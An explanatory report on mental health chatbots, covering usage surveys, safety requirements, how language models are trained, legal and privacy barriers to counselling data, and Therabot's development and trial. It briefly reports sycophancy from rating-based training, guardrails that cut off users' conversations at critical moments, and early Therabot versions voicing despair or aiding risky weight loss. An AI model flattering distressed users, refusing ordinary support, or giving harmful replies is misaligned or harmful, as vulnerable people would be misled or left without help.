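# Safe mental health chatbots: scarce training data and what developers fail to foresee

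## What are mental health chatbots, and what does "safe" mean for them?

A mental health chatbot is a computer program that exchanges messages with a person about distress, mood or mental illness. Some are built only for this purpose. Others, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, handle almost any subject, and people also talk to them about their troubles. The idea dates to 1966, when Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist. Since the early 2020s, chatbots have come to generate their replies instead of drawing them from a script, and millions of people now use them for support.

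### Four kinds of system

The oldest kind is the rule-based program. Its designers write every reply in advance and arrange the replies in a decision tree. For example, a user who taps "anxious" gets a breathing exercise, and a user who types a word on a crisis list gets a helpline number. Woebot and Wysa, two much-studied apps, started this way, leading users through exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a treatment in which people learn to examine and change habits of thought. Shankar, Lim and Xu (2026), in *Barriers and Facilitators to the Use of Large Language Model-Based Conversational Agents*, describe the benefits as modest and the dialogue as inflexible. But a clinician can read every sentence such a program could display before anyone uses it. Lee, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Before and After ChatGPT*, write that many services still avoid newer designs because of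 this predictability. Of the 28 agents reviewed in *Current Landscape of Mental Health Conversational Agents From a Trauma-Informed Care Lens*, 16 ran on rules, nine mixed rules with generated text, and one was fully generative.

Therapy chatbots built on language models compose a new reply to each message. A language model is a program that produces text by calculating, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Therabot, a research system, uses two existing models that its developers trained further on CBT dialogues curated by experts, and a separate model that screens messages for signs of crisis. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 systems of this kind and found that several keep parts of older rule-based chatbots. In a later, generative version of Woebot, a filter first checks each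 message, then the program looks for an answer in a vetted library and uses the language model only where the library is inadequate.

A general-purpose chatbot also runs on a language model, but nobody designed it as a treatment, and its developer may learn only afterwards what people use it for. Companion apps such as Replika offer a lasting character who acts as a friend or partner. According to Psychiatric Times (2026), more than 250 million people have downloaded a companion app.

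These kinds of chatbot overlap, and a product's label is weak evidence of what it does in conversation. *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI* groups Replika with Woebot as a product marketed for mental health support. *Barriers to understanding how many people use AI for mental health support* (Bodner, Lim and colleagues, 2026) suggests that some chatbots may already deliver what counts as therapy while their makers deny it to avoid regulators, and that others claim to offer therapy without following any evidence-based method.

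### How many people use them

Two polls taken within the same two weeks produced different estimates of how many US adults use AI for their mental health. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 US adults on 17–23 February 2026, and *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that one in ten used chatbots for emotional support, as did one in five of those under 30. SSRS's *KFF Tracking Poll on Health Information and Trust*, which surveyed 1,343 US adults between 24 February and 2 March, found that 16% had used AI in the past year for mental health information or advice. The wording probably explains much of the gap, since someone who looks up the side effects of an antidepressant is seeking information rather than emotional support.

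Estimates vary more for young people. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 in November 2025 and found that 19.2% had at some time asked a chatbot for advice when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed. That was up from 13.1% in the team's previous survey, which used slightly different wording. *General-purpose AI as a source of mental health support amongst 24,000 adolescents* (Okechukwu, Bear and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 24,132 pupils in England, mostly in Oxfordshire and Liverpool, between February and May 2025, and found that only 2.7% said they got mental health support from chatbots. Those pupils chose their sources of support from a list that also included websites, friends and specialist services. A teenager who had asked ChatGPT how to calm down before an exam would say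 yes to the American question but might well not select chatbots from the English list.

Bodner and colleagues pooled the surveys they could find up to April 2026. Published figures ranged from 3% to 70% of AI users, with a weighted average of about 27%. This average may be too high. Polls that verified who was answering averaged 19%, while the others averaged 35.8%, and the review cites research suggesting that bots may write 30–50% of responses to unverified online surveys.

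The practice looks much rarer in transcripts than in polls. McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, ran an automated classifier over 620,699 ChatGPT conversations. In 0.21% of them, a real person explicitly sought help with a psychological problem, while 4.90% touched on mental health at all. Conversations involving an acute crisis are rarer still. These numbers are consistent with the polls, because someone who uses ChatGPT daily for work and once a month for comfort counts as a user in a survey but contributes few such conversations to the transcripts. A fair reading is that between one in ten and one in six US adults, and about one in five young people, had used a chatbot this way by early 2026.

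### What safety asks for

Olisaeloka and colleagues define user safety as protecting people from psychological, physical and informational harm, and protecting their privacy and wellbeing. Within a conversation, this means a chatbot must meet four requirements.

The chatbot should avoid doing harm itself, whether by giving dangerous information, inventing medical facts or agreeing with a delusion. It should recognise risk, even when the person only hints at it. It should respond well, which for someone in danger means asking about it directly, staying on the subject and not lecturing. And it should get the person to human help when a program isn't enough, a step usually called the hand-off.

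A system can meet one of these demands and fail another. For example, it may detect every mention of suicide but respond only with a phone number for the wrong country. In the 21 systems that Olisaeloka and colleagues reviewed, human oversight was limited and most procedures for referring people in crisis were underdeveloped. Shankar and colleagues found that 21 of 27 studies reported inadequate crisis detection, but this figure doesn't measure how often a given chatbot misses a crisis.

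The importance of each demand depends on the conversation. In their transcript study, McBain and colleagues propose sorting conversations into three tiers. Crises need reliable detection and escalation. Requests for clinical help need accurate, appropriate answers and sensible referral. Everyday talk about feelings and relationships may need attention to problems that develop more slowly, such as growing dependence on the chatbot.

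A chatbot that refuses to discuss mental health gives no harmful advice, so it gets a perfect score on a test that counts only harmful replies. But it fails the other three demands, and refusing can hurt users. One study in the review by Shankar and colleagues documented guardrails that harmed users by cutting off therapeutic conversations at critical moments. *Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support* (Dolan, 2026) describes a 2024 interview study of 19 users in which safety guardrails sometimes left people feeling rejected. These studies show that the harm occurs, but not how often.

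How much harm a chatbot's refusal does depends on who else knows the user is seeking help. In the American youth survey by McBain and colleagues, 63.3% of those who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had told nobody that they did so. If the chatbot ends the conversation, there may be no one else to notice what they said. Among the 662 English pupils who used chatbots for support, 92.1% had other support as well, so most of them would still have somewhere to turn after a refusal. The remaining 52 had used only AI, and a bare refusal is worst for people like them.

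A chatbot still doesn't have to answer every question. It can withhold dangerous information and keep talking, ask whether the person is safe right now, and offer a way to reach someone. When one assistant in the review by Olisaeloka and colleagues detects suicide or self-harm as a topic, it bypasses the language model and sends prewritten replies that point to crisis lines. This removes the danger of an improvised answer, but the person gets a stock reply when they may most want to be heard.

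### Edge cases

An edge case is a situation that is rare in a system's data and tests, and so easy for its developers to miss. Suppose a man mentions to a general-purpose chatbot that he doesn't expect to see the summer. Twenty messages later, he asks for help writing care instructions for his dog, then a note to go with some tools he is returning to a friend, then a list of the accounts his sister would need to get into. Each request is ordinary, but together they could come from someone with a terminal illness putting his affairs in order or from someone planning suicide. In either case, a good reply starts by asking what is going on. A developer who had tested only messages that state the danger outright would not have seen how the chatbot handles this situation.

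Even rare situations can affect many people when millions use chatbots for their mental health. Stade and colleagues estimate in *Current Real-World Use of Large Language Models for Mental Health* that 13 to 17 million US adults may use general-purpose models this way. A situation that arises for one user in 10,000 would affect 1,300 to 1,700 of them. A developer who checked 500 users at random would have about a 95% chance of finding no one in that situation.

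### How a language model is made

Developers make a chatbot's language model in three main steps.

The first is pretraining. The developer collects an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web and books, and splits it into tokens (words or fragments of words). The model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that really came next more probable. In symbols, training lowers the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over all the tokens xₜ in the text. The model learns grammar, facts and the way people write about misery in novels, textbooks and forums. The text contains very little private counselling, because counsellors don't publish their sessions. The pretrained model is also not yet a helper, and may continue a despairing post with more despair.

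The second step is fine-tuning on example replies. The arithmetic is the same, but the text is now a much smaller set of messages paired with the answers the developer wants. Makers of therapy chatbots usually begin here, with a pretrained model that another company built, and their fine-tuning sets can be tiny. In the systems Olisaeloka and colleagues describe, VCounselor's developers used 80 annotated counselling cases, TeaBot's used 240 examples of distorted thinking, and DrBot's used 7,000 lines of therapy transcripts. Psy-LLM, a Chinese system, had 56,000 question-and-answer pairs. For comparison, Meta pretrained LLaMA 2, one of the two models inside Therabot, on about two trillion tokens.

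The third step is reinforcement learning from ratings. Raters compare two replies to the same message and pick the better one. The developer trains a second model to give each reply a score r, such that the probability of a rater preferring reply A to reply B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The developer then trains the chatbot's model further to produce replies with high scores. People tend to like agreement, so agreeable replies can get higher scores. This can lead to sycophancy, a model's tendency to please the user when it should not. OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 for this reason. Raters also see only the reply and cannot know how the person who received it was doing a week later.

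Conversation data therefore matters most in the second and third steps, when developers can train the model on examples of skilled support and on skilled judgements about it. Some developers skip training and instead put written instructions before the user's messages, a method called prompting. Nine of the 21 systems in the same review used prompting, alone or with fine-tuning. Developers can write these instructions without counselling conversations, but they still need some to test whether the instructions work.

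### Four kinds of data

When developers say that they lack data, they can mean any of four things.

Developers may lack training examples in which someone in distress receives a good reply. They may also lack test cases, which have to stay out of the training set because otherwise a high score may reflect only memorization. They may lack records of what people type in real use, or of what happened to those people afterwards.

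Having one kind of data does not give a developer the others. A company with a popular general-purpose chatbot has a vast record of real use, but that record doesn't show what happens to users after they close the window. Records of use can become training examples, as when Woebot's developers trained its generative version on earlier users' conversations, but someone first has to judge which replies were good.

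Researchers have often tested chatbots without any outcome data. Cho's *Large Language Model–Based Chatbots and Agentic AI for Mental Health Counseling* reviewed 20 counselling systems described up to May 2025. Eighteen of the studies used automatic language measures such as BLEU and ROUGE, which score a reply largely by how many words and phrases it shares with a reference answer. A reply that leaves out "not" can reverse the meaning of a good answer while still sharing most of its words. None of the studies reported a registered randomised trial or independent clinical validation in a real care setting.

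Controlled trials have produced outcome data on mental health chatbots. Orygen's *How effective is artificial intelligence (AI) in youth mental health interventions?* lists 12 trials published by the end of April 2026, covering 13 chatbots and 2,620 young people. Shankar and colleagues report that the groups in the Therabot trial differed by 0.845 standard deviations on a standard depression questionnaire, a large effect.

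Trials of this size can show whether the average person feels better, but they are poor at detecting rare harm. The 12 trials average about 218 participants each. If none of 218 chatbot users came to serious harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 1.4%, by the usual rule of thumb of dividing three by the number of people. Researchers would also have to look for harm to detect it, and Olisaeloka and colleagues found that few of the studies they reviewed monitored adverse events systematically.

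## Why are real counselling conversations so hard to obtain?

Most counselling leaves no transcript. After a session, the therapist writes a few lines about the client's mood, what they discussed and what to try next time. Therapists record some sessions, mainly for trainee supervision or research trials, but clients usually consent only to that specific use.

Recording more sessions would take work that a busy clinic has little reason to do. Mandal, Adhikary and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review of Datasets for Clinical Mental Health AI Systems*, advise researchers to film sessions and give each speaker a separate microphone so that software can tell the voices apart. Authorised staff should then transcribe the sessions by hand or with speech recognition on their own computers, because sending the audio to an outside service would expose the client. An ethics committee must first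 approve the project, and each client must consent.

Text-based services, such as text helplines and chatbots, avoid the recording problem because they store each message automatically. Some have built up millions of conversations, but permission to use them is hard to get.

### What the law allows

In the United States, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) governs the health records that clinics, insurers and their contractors hold. Its Privacy Rule treats nearly all health information alike, but gives psychotherapy notes extra protection. HHS, the US health department, defines these as notes that a mental health professional writes to document or analyse the contents of a counselling conversation, and keeps apart from the rest of the patient's record. The definition excludes diagnoses, symptoms, prescriptions, test results and treatment plans, which get only the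 ordinary protection. With few exceptions, a clinic needs the patient's authorisation before it discloses psychotherapy notes to anyone, even another clinician who is treating the same patient. Chatbot developers can therefore get a diagnosis more easily than any account of the conversation, which would be more useful to them.

According to Loma Linda University Health, one exception lets a clinic use psychotherapy notes without authorisation in its own training programmes, where students and practitioners learn counselling under supervision. A company training a language model would have a hard time relying on this exception, because its wording describes people learning a skill.

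HIPAA's rules are looser for ordinary records. A clinic can release them without authorisation once it has removed 18 kinds of identifier, including names, phone numbers and most dates, as long as it doesn't know that someone could still identify the patient from what remains. This works well for a table of blood pressures, but much less well for a record of someone talking about their life for an hour.

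Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Processing of special categories of personal data*, prohibits the processing of health data, with ten exceptions. Therapists can keep records because one exception permits processing for treatment by someone with a duty of secrecy. A developer who wants the same records needs another exception, usually either the person's explicit consent to a specified purpose or scientific research that has a basis in EU or national law and suitable safeguards. Consent to therapy therefore doesn't cover training a chatbot. Member states may also add their own conditions for health data, so a project that pools sessions from Finnish and Italian clinics may have to satisfy two sets of rules. A further exception covers data that people have plainly made public themselves, which is one reason developers turn to online forums instead.

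EU governments want to loosen the GDPR for AI, but this would do little to make counselling conversations easier to obtain. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reported in October 2026 that the governments had agreed on their position. The European Parliament probably won't settle its own until February 2027, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), and the two then have to negotiate. The governments' text would let developers train on personal data without consent where they have a legitimate interest that outweighs the interests of the people concerned. Health data would get a much narrower exception. A paper from the Council of the EU describes it as meant for developers who don't aim to process such data but end up with some anyway. Under the agreed text, KIberblick explains, a company that finds health data in its training set must delete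 it or, if that is technically impossible, keep it out of the model's output. This would help a company that copies much of the web and picks up someone's account of their depression, but not a team that sets out to collect counselling sessions.

Another clause in the same text, on pseudonymised data, might matter more. In such data, codes replace names and someone keeps the key. The data would not count as personal for a recipient who cannot identify the people behind it, so a clinic could, in principle, hand coded transcripts to a developer. But the developer would have to be unable to work out who the clients are, which is difficult to promise with free text.

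### Why removing names isn't enough

Software can delete names, phone numbers and addresses from a transcript, but the person's story stays. Suppose a client says that she is a midwife, that she has twins and that her brother died this year. In her city of 500,000 adults, say one in 1,000 is a midwife, one in 50 has twins and one in 100 lost a brother in the past year. If these facts are independent of one another, the expected number of people who fit all three is

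500,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/50 × 1/100 = 0.1.

A woman who does fit the description is therefore very probably the only one, and her colleagues would recognise her. An editor could remove the job, the twins and the brother, but the session may be about her brother's death, and the therapist's replies would not make sense without it. Removing such details can make a transcript safer, but a model would often need them to learn how a good counsellor responds.

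Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, measured how much a language model can work out about someone from a single conversation. Using real people would have meant collecting the facts the researchers wanted to protect, so they drew 240 profiles from a large US government health survey, 80 each from people with low, moderate and serious distress. Claude Sonnet 4.6 played each person, with instructions to write briefly, treat personal information as private and deflect when something felt too sensitive. GPT-5.4, without access to the profile, played a supportive chatbot. The researchers then gave GPT-5.4 the finished transcript and asked it for up to three ranked guesses about each of 21 attributes, including age, occupation, income and severity of depression.

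The model found evidence for about nine attributes in an average conversation. Its first guess was right 76.5% of the time, and at least one of its three guesses was right 94.3% of the time. Of the 21 attributes in the whole profile, it recovered about 6.9 with its first guesses and 8.5 with all three. In 239 of the 240 conversations it correctly inferred at least one of six sensitive facts about the person's mental health, and in 108 it inferred all six. It inferred only slightly more from long conversations than from short ones, and no more about people in serious distress than about people in little distress. In the worst case it reconstructed the profile of a married 43-year-old mother with a master's degree who treated patients in a hospital, had anxiety and depression, and had received counselling in the past year.

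Some of those guesses were easy. The distress scale has only three levels, so three different guesses always include the right one, and a model that always guesses "heterosexual" will usually be right. The study also did not name anyone, which would require matching the inferred facts against another source, such as a staff directory or a social media profile.

A comparison with real sessions suggests that the danger may be greater than the headline numbers imply. The researchers ran the same model over HOPE, a set of counselling transcripts available online, and found evidence for almost the same number of attributes per conversation, 9.11 against 9.03 in the synthetic ones, but the attributes were very different. Severity of depression came up in 86% of the synthetic conversations and 27% of the real ones, while age came up in 47% and 88%, sex in 25% and 86%, and education in 28% and 60%.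 Real clients mention a husband, a degree or a retirement date in passing, while a language model playing a distressed person mostly talks about symptoms. The study therefore probably overstates how often one chat reveals a diagnosis and understates how often it reveals who is speaking. The second error matters more for anonymising transcripts, because age, sex and education narrow down who the speaker could be. HOPE is an imperfect comparison, since its sessions vary in quality and involve a human counsellor, and nobody can check the model's guesses against the clients' real details.

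Audio and video pose a greater privacy risk than text because a voice or a face identifies someone directly. Mandal and colleagues add that text, sound and video together can reveal more than each would alone, and that most anonymisation methods deal with only one of them.

### Three breaches of trust

Sharing also depends on whether people believe what a service tells them about their data, and three well-known cases have given them reasons to doubt it.

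Merely storing an account of what patients say is a risk for clinics, even if they never choose to share it. An intruder stole the records of about 33,000 patients, including therapists' notes on their sessions, from Vastaamo, a Finnish chain of psychotherapy clinics. In October 2020, after the company had failed to pay a ransom, the extortionist published some of the records and wrote to patients directly, demanding money to keep theirs private. Storing full transcripts would be riskier still, because they contain far more than a therapist's notes.

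Crisis Text Line is a US charity whose volunteers answer text messages from people in crisis. In January 2022, Levine's Politico article *Suicide hotline shares data with for-profit spinoff, raising ethical questions* reported that the charity was sharing data from its conversations with Loris.ai, a company it had spun off. Loris used the data to build AI systems that help customer service agents understand the sentiment in a chat, according to the BBC's *Mental health helpline ends data-sharing relationship*.

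The charity first defended itself by saying the data was anonymous. Crisis Text Line's *On Mental Health, Data, and Why Your Privacy Matters* described its software for scrubbing personal details and denied selling or sharing identifiable data with any company. Critics still objected to how the data was used. WIRED's *The Real Harm of Crisis Text Line's Data Sharing* invited readers to imagine texting the helpline and learning that their conversation would help a subsidiary build a customer support tool. Learning this might discourage people from texting. Consent was also doubtful. The Waltonian, a student newspaper, noted that the disclosure texters accepted ran to about 50 paragraphs, and few people in a crisis will read that much. Three days after Politico's report, Crisis Text Line's *An Update on Data Privacy, Our Community and Our Service* announced the end of the arrangement. One of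 the charity's board members wrote publicly that they had been "wrong" to agree to it.

BetterHelp, an online counselling company, asked new customers to fill in a questionnaire on topics such as depression, suicidal thoughts and medication, and promised to keep their health data private. According to the FTC, the US consumer protection regulator, it then gave email addresses, IP addresses and questionnaire information to Facebook, Snapchat, Criteo and Pinterest for advertising. It also used information about which customers had been in therapy to have Facebook find similar people and show them BetterHelp's advertisements, which brought in tens of thousands of paying users. The FTC didn't accuse BetterHelp of sharing the counselling sessions themselves, but customers may not draw that distinction when deciding what to tell an online service.

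The FTC's order against BetterHelp, which MLex's *US FTC gives final approval to order banning BetterHelp* (2023) dates to July 2023, required the company to pay $7.8 million towards refunds for such a breach. BetterHelp also had to set up a comprehensive privacy programme, get express consent before disclosing personal information to certain third parties, and limit how long it keeps health data. A company with such a limit on data retention can't easily keep years of conversations in case they prove useful for training.

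It is hard to tell how many people these cases have deterred from seeking help, because WIRED's question is a thought experiment and people who decide against texting a helpline leave no record. The effect on institutions is easier to see. A clinic manager who shares transcripts risks extortion, scandal or a regulator's order, while most of the benefit goes to others.

### What researchers can get

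In their review, Mandal and colleagues found 560 records and narrowed them to only 89 datasets with real clinical data on mental health. The following figures come from counting the entries in their catalogue.

| Access | Datasets | Who can use them | What they include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 22 | Anyone | 15 sets of brain scans or brain-wave recordings; speech and text from 162 people in China |
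| Restricted | 17 | Researchers who apply, often with ethical approval | Diagnostic interviews; 38 recordings of counselling |
| Private | 50 | The institution that collected them and a few partners | Records of 6 million visits by a million US students |

Most of the datasets have fewer than 200 participants, and nearly all are meant to help a program detect an illness or estimate its severity. Brain scans are of little use for teaching a chatbot to reply. The recorded interviews are mostly a poor fit too, because the interviewer is checking a list of symptoms rather than trying to help, as a counsellor would. One of the seven public datasets without brain data is a list of about 44,000 words, with ratings of how strongly people associate each word with anxiety.

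Only one of the 89 datasets, a Chinese one called MEDIC, has what a developer would need to train a model on therapeutic replies. It consists of 38 recordings from ten people. Its makers built it for detecting empathy, and access is restricted.

Restricted access is a particular problem for companies. Researchers have to apply with a defined purpose, and Mandal and colleagues say one benefit of this system is that it helps keep the data from commercial use. A start-up building a therapy chatbot may be the kind of applicant the rules are meant to exclude, even if the data would make its product safer.

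The catalogue covers only clinical data, so it leaves out collections such as HOPE and ESConv, an open set of emotional support conversations. Researchers rely heavily on the few such collections that exist. Lee and colleagues reviewed 146 studies of supportive dialogue systems and found so many that used ESConv that they analysed those studies as a separate category.

### Who is missing

*Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (Kwesi, Cao and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research showing that usable mental health data tends to come from people willing to volunteer sensitive information. Datasets can therefore miss some of those who need help, including marginalised groups and people who guard their privacy.

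People in acute crisis are hard to include because consent is hardest to get when the conversation matters most. A counsellor talking to someone who may be about to attempt suicide shouldn't stop to go through a research form. Even a modest difference in consent can thin out these conversations. Suppose suicidal thoughts come up in 5% of a clinic's sessions, and that clients allow recording in 20% of those sessions and 60% of the others. The share of recordings that involve suicidal thoughts is then

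(0.05 × 0.2) / (0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95 × 0.6) ≈ 1.7%.

A dataset of 200 sessions would contain three or four in which someone talks about wanting to die, instead of ten. That is too few for training and testing, let alone for covering the different ways people talk about it.

Clients who drop out are also underrepresented in collections of counselling conversations. Someone who finds the first session useless and never returns contributes at most one conversation, while someone who likes the therapist may contribute twenty. A model trained on such a collection therefore has many examples of counselling that went well enough to continue and very few of what drove people away.

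Adolescents usually need a parent's permission to take part in research. But in the survey by McBain and colleagues, most of the young Americans who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had told no one. Asking their parents for permission would reveal the secret, so studies that require permission will mostly recruit teenagers whose parents already know.

Language is the best-documented gap. Most of the datasets that Mandal and colleagues found come from English-speaking or Chinese-speaking places, and most other countries on their list have only one or two. Hindi, Arabic, Bengali, Portuguese and the major African languages are rare or absent. Translating English data would fill only part of this gap, because people describe distress differently across cultures. The review cites research in which Americans with anxiety commonly feared a heart attack, while Cambodians spoke of "limb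 blockage", a tightness or soreness in the arms and legs. A chatbot that has learned only the American pattern could mistake the Cambodian description for a muscle problem. One Malaysian study also found that models' success at detecting depression varied with the speaker's dialect, even within the same language.

Most of the datasets cover schizophrenia or depression, and far fewer cover anxiety or bipolar disorder.

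### Why transcripts rarely come with outcomes

Even a perfect transcript doesn't show whether the conversation helped. To find that out, someone has to measure how the person was doing before it and again weeks or months later, then link both results to the right conversation. Many clinical datasets include a score from a questionnaire such as the PHQ-9, which has nine questions about depression and is scored from 0 to 27, but the score is usually used to train a program to estimate it from the person's speech. It records how ill someone was at only one point. Mandal and colleagues list the lack of data that follows people over time among the field's main gaps.

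Privacy protection makes it even harder to learn what happened to clients after a conversation. Linking a transcript to a later questionnaire, hospital admission or death certificate requires the client's name or a code that can be traced to it. The most thorough way to anonymise a transcript is to destroy that link to the client, but then nobody can add an outcome later. If the researchers keep the link, the transcript remains personal data under the GDPR for anyone who can use it to identify the client.

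Many helplines never had a way to link a conversation to a particular person, and people use them partly because they don't have to say who they are. A helpline could ask whether it may get in touch a month later, but some people would refuse and others wouldn't reply, for reasons that could range from a changed phone number to a death. Even when a helpline learns that someone's condition has changed, it is hard to attribute the change to one conversation. Someone who feels better in March, after talking to a counsellor in January, may also have started medication or left a bad job.

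### How much sits in private hands

Most university teams have no real counselling conversations to work with, but some companies and charities do. By early 2022, according to Becker's Hospital Review, Crisis Text Line had exchanged 219 million messages since its launch in 2013 and claimed to have the largest mental health dataset in the world. The Waltonian put the number of conversations at 6.7 million, whereas MEDIC contains 38 recordings. The Crisis Text Line conversations are also with people in crisis, the group that is hardest to include in research datasets.

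Developers of general-purpose chatbots may have even more of these conversations. At the rate that McBain and colleagues found in ChatGPT transcripts, a million conversations would include about 2,100 explicit requests for help with a psychological problem. A popular chatbot could collect more of these requests in a day than the research field has published in decades, although its developer would still have to find them among unrelated conversations.

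In the United States, these companies may also be freer than a clinic to use the conversations they hold, because HIPAA generally doesn't apply to them. Kwesi and colleagues interviewed 21 Americans in August and September 2024 who used general-purpose chatbots for their mental health. Some believed that HIPAA protected these chats as it protects what they tell a licensed therapist, though the sample is too small to show how common this mistake is. A developer that trains on such conversations without clearly telling users risks the same reaction that Crisis Text Line met, however well it removes the names.

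The reaction might be milder if the data went to different people for a different purpose. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US watchdog, had once called Crisis Text Line a model steward of personal data. When Crisis Text Line came under attack, EPIC told The Verge, as quoted in *Crisis Text Line stops sharing conversation data with AI company*, that its praise had concerned the sharing of scrubbed data with academic researchers, and that it could have raised ethical concerns about the transfer to Loris had it known. Texters may not share EPIC's view, but it suggests that access to these archives may depend as much on who wants the conversations, and why, as on how thoroughly they have been scrubbed.

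## What happens when a model learns from forums, training videos or scripted dialogues?

Developers who cannot get real counselling sessions must train their chatbots on other material. Therabot's developers, at Dartmouth College in the United States, tried online forums, then psychotherapy training videos, and finally dialogues they wrote themselves. The chatbot behaved very differently after each. The first two attempts failed, and most of the public evidence about them comes from interviews with Nicholas Jacobson, the clinical psychologist who leads the project with the psychiatrist Michael Heinz.

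### A model that learned from forums

The team began in 2019 by training a language model on hundreds of thousands of conversations from forums where people support one another. This was reasonable because research on groups such as cancer survivors had linked these forums to better mental health, as Jacobson explained in *Can a Chatbot Treat Depression?* (2025), an interview on the podcast What's Your Problem? But when the researchers told the model they felt depressed and asked what to do, it replied (in Jacobson's paraphrase) that it felt depressed too, had a hard time getting out of bed and wanted its life to be over.

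The model was imitating its data. Someone who posts about depression on a forum often gets a reply from another depressed person who describes the same experience. That can comfort the first person, who learns that they are not alone and may later read that the other person got better. A chatbot has no such experience to share, so when it imitates these replies, it conveys only the despair. Belonging to a forum can be good for people even if a typical post on it would be a terrible reply from a therapist.

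### A model that learned from training videos

The researchers then trained a new model on thousands of videos that show psychologists how to do therapy, some with consenting patients and others with actors. The model answered "Mm-hmm" to the same question about feeling depressed, and "Go on" when pressed further. Within about five exchanges it would often trace the user's problems to their mother, even though nobody had mentioned her, Jacobson told another podcast, Depresh Mode. The team's clinicians judged about one in ten of its replies acceptable.

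In a therapist's office, "mm-hmm" comes with a nod and an attentive face, and it invites the client to keep talking. A transcript records only the word. The way language models learn probably made this problem worse. Suppose therapists in the videos answer a sad remark with "mm-hmm" 15% of the time and otherwise say something specific to the client, so that no other reply occurs more than once in 1,000 cases. "Mm-hmm" is then by far the most likely single reply, so a model that always picks the most likely reply would say it every time, even though therapists say something else 85% of the time.

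The remarks about mothers may have a similar cause. Most of what a good therapist says fits only one client, but nearly everyone has parents, so a comment about them is likely to fit even when the model has little information about the user. Students can learn from the same videos because they see the nod and already know how to hold a conversation.

### A model that learned from written dialogues

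The researchers wrote the training data themselves. They started from treatment manuals, which describe a treatment session by session so that different therapists can deliver it in the same way. They used only manuals for treatments that had worked in randomised trials, and went through them chapter by chapter to pick the techniques that would work in a text chat. For each dialogue, they invented a patient with a problem and a personality, then wrote both the patient's messages and the replies they wanted from Therabot. A second team member reviewed every dialogue before it went into the training set.

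According to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025), the team behind the "expert-written" dialogues included a psychiatrist and a clinical psychologist, but Jacobson says that postdoctoral researchers, graduate students and undergraduates also wrote them.

By about May 2022, six months before ChatGPT's release, the team judged nine in ten replies acceptable, up from one in ten. The researchers were grading their own work, and language models had improved since 2019. But better models can't be the whole explanation, because a stronger model trained to imitate the same forum would probably have reproduced its despair more convincingly.

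The team spent the next two years trying to make Therabot respond badly. Earlier versions would help a user lose weight without accounting for a possible eating disorder. The researchers also had it discuss the ethics of suicide, to check that its replies could not strengthen someone's intent. Whenever they found a bad reply, they wrote new training dialogues to correct it, and they continued until they stopped finding any.

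Therabot's developers also had to decide how it should behave when a conversation became dangerous. In *The AI Chatbot Will See You Now*, Jacobson told Hepburn that much of the training data shows crisis support, because someone willing to talk to Therabot may not be willing to talk to anyone else. Therabot therefore keeps talking while a flashing button offers emergency numbers. If a user declares love for it, it asks what makes them feel that way and does not say it back.

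According to Valley News (2026), Heinz said the team trained its own model from scratch, but Jacobson told Hepburn that the versions in the trial were fine-tuned from Falcon and LLaMA 2. Therabot therefore kept much of what those models had learned from the internet.

### What the trial found

In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau recruited 210 adults across the United States through advertisements on Meta's platforms. The participants had symptoms of depression or generalised anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers gave 106 of them the chatbot, Therabot, for eight weeks, with daily prompts to use it during the first four, and put the other 104 on a waiting list.

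After four weeks, average scores on the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire had fallen by 6.13 points in the Therabot group and 2.63 in the waitlist group. The Mental Elf's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, an outside appraisal, reports falls of 7.93 and 4.22 after eight weeks. Clinicians usually consider a five-point fall meaningful. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* announced a 51% reduction in depression symptoms, but that figure describes only the Therabot group, and the waitlist group improved more than half as much over eight weeks without the chatbot.

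The size of the effect is uncertain. The gap of 3.5 points at four weeks is about 0.58 standard deviations of the change in score, a medium effect. The published figure for depression is larger, at 0.845, presumably because it came from a statistical model rather than the raw averages. The researchers reported effects of 0.84 for anxiety (95% confidence interval 0.38 to 1.30) and 0.82 for concerns about weight (0.26 to 1.37), so the true benefits could be anywhere from small to very large. The result for weight concerns is also weak evidence about treating eating disorders, because, as *The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care* points out, the people in that group were at risk but did not have an established disorder.

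Participants knew whether they had the chatbot, and they rated their own symptoms, so hope may have improved some of the scores. About 27% were also receiving other treatment. John Torous, a psychiatrist who was not involved in the study, said in The Star's *This therapist helped clients feel better. It was AI* (2025) that ChatGPT or even a game of Tetris might have had a similar effect. Jacobson replied that comparing Therabot with waiting was reasonable because most people with these conditions get no treatment. That is a fair defence of testing whether Therabot is better than waiting, but the comparison doesn't show which part of Therabot helped.

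In a letter in MindSite News, *Therabot Study Flawed and Biased*, a psychologist objected that Therabot's developer had also run the trial. The developers' stake has since grown because Jacobson and Heinz have founded a company, Therabot Labs, to bring the chatbot into wider use, according to Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026).

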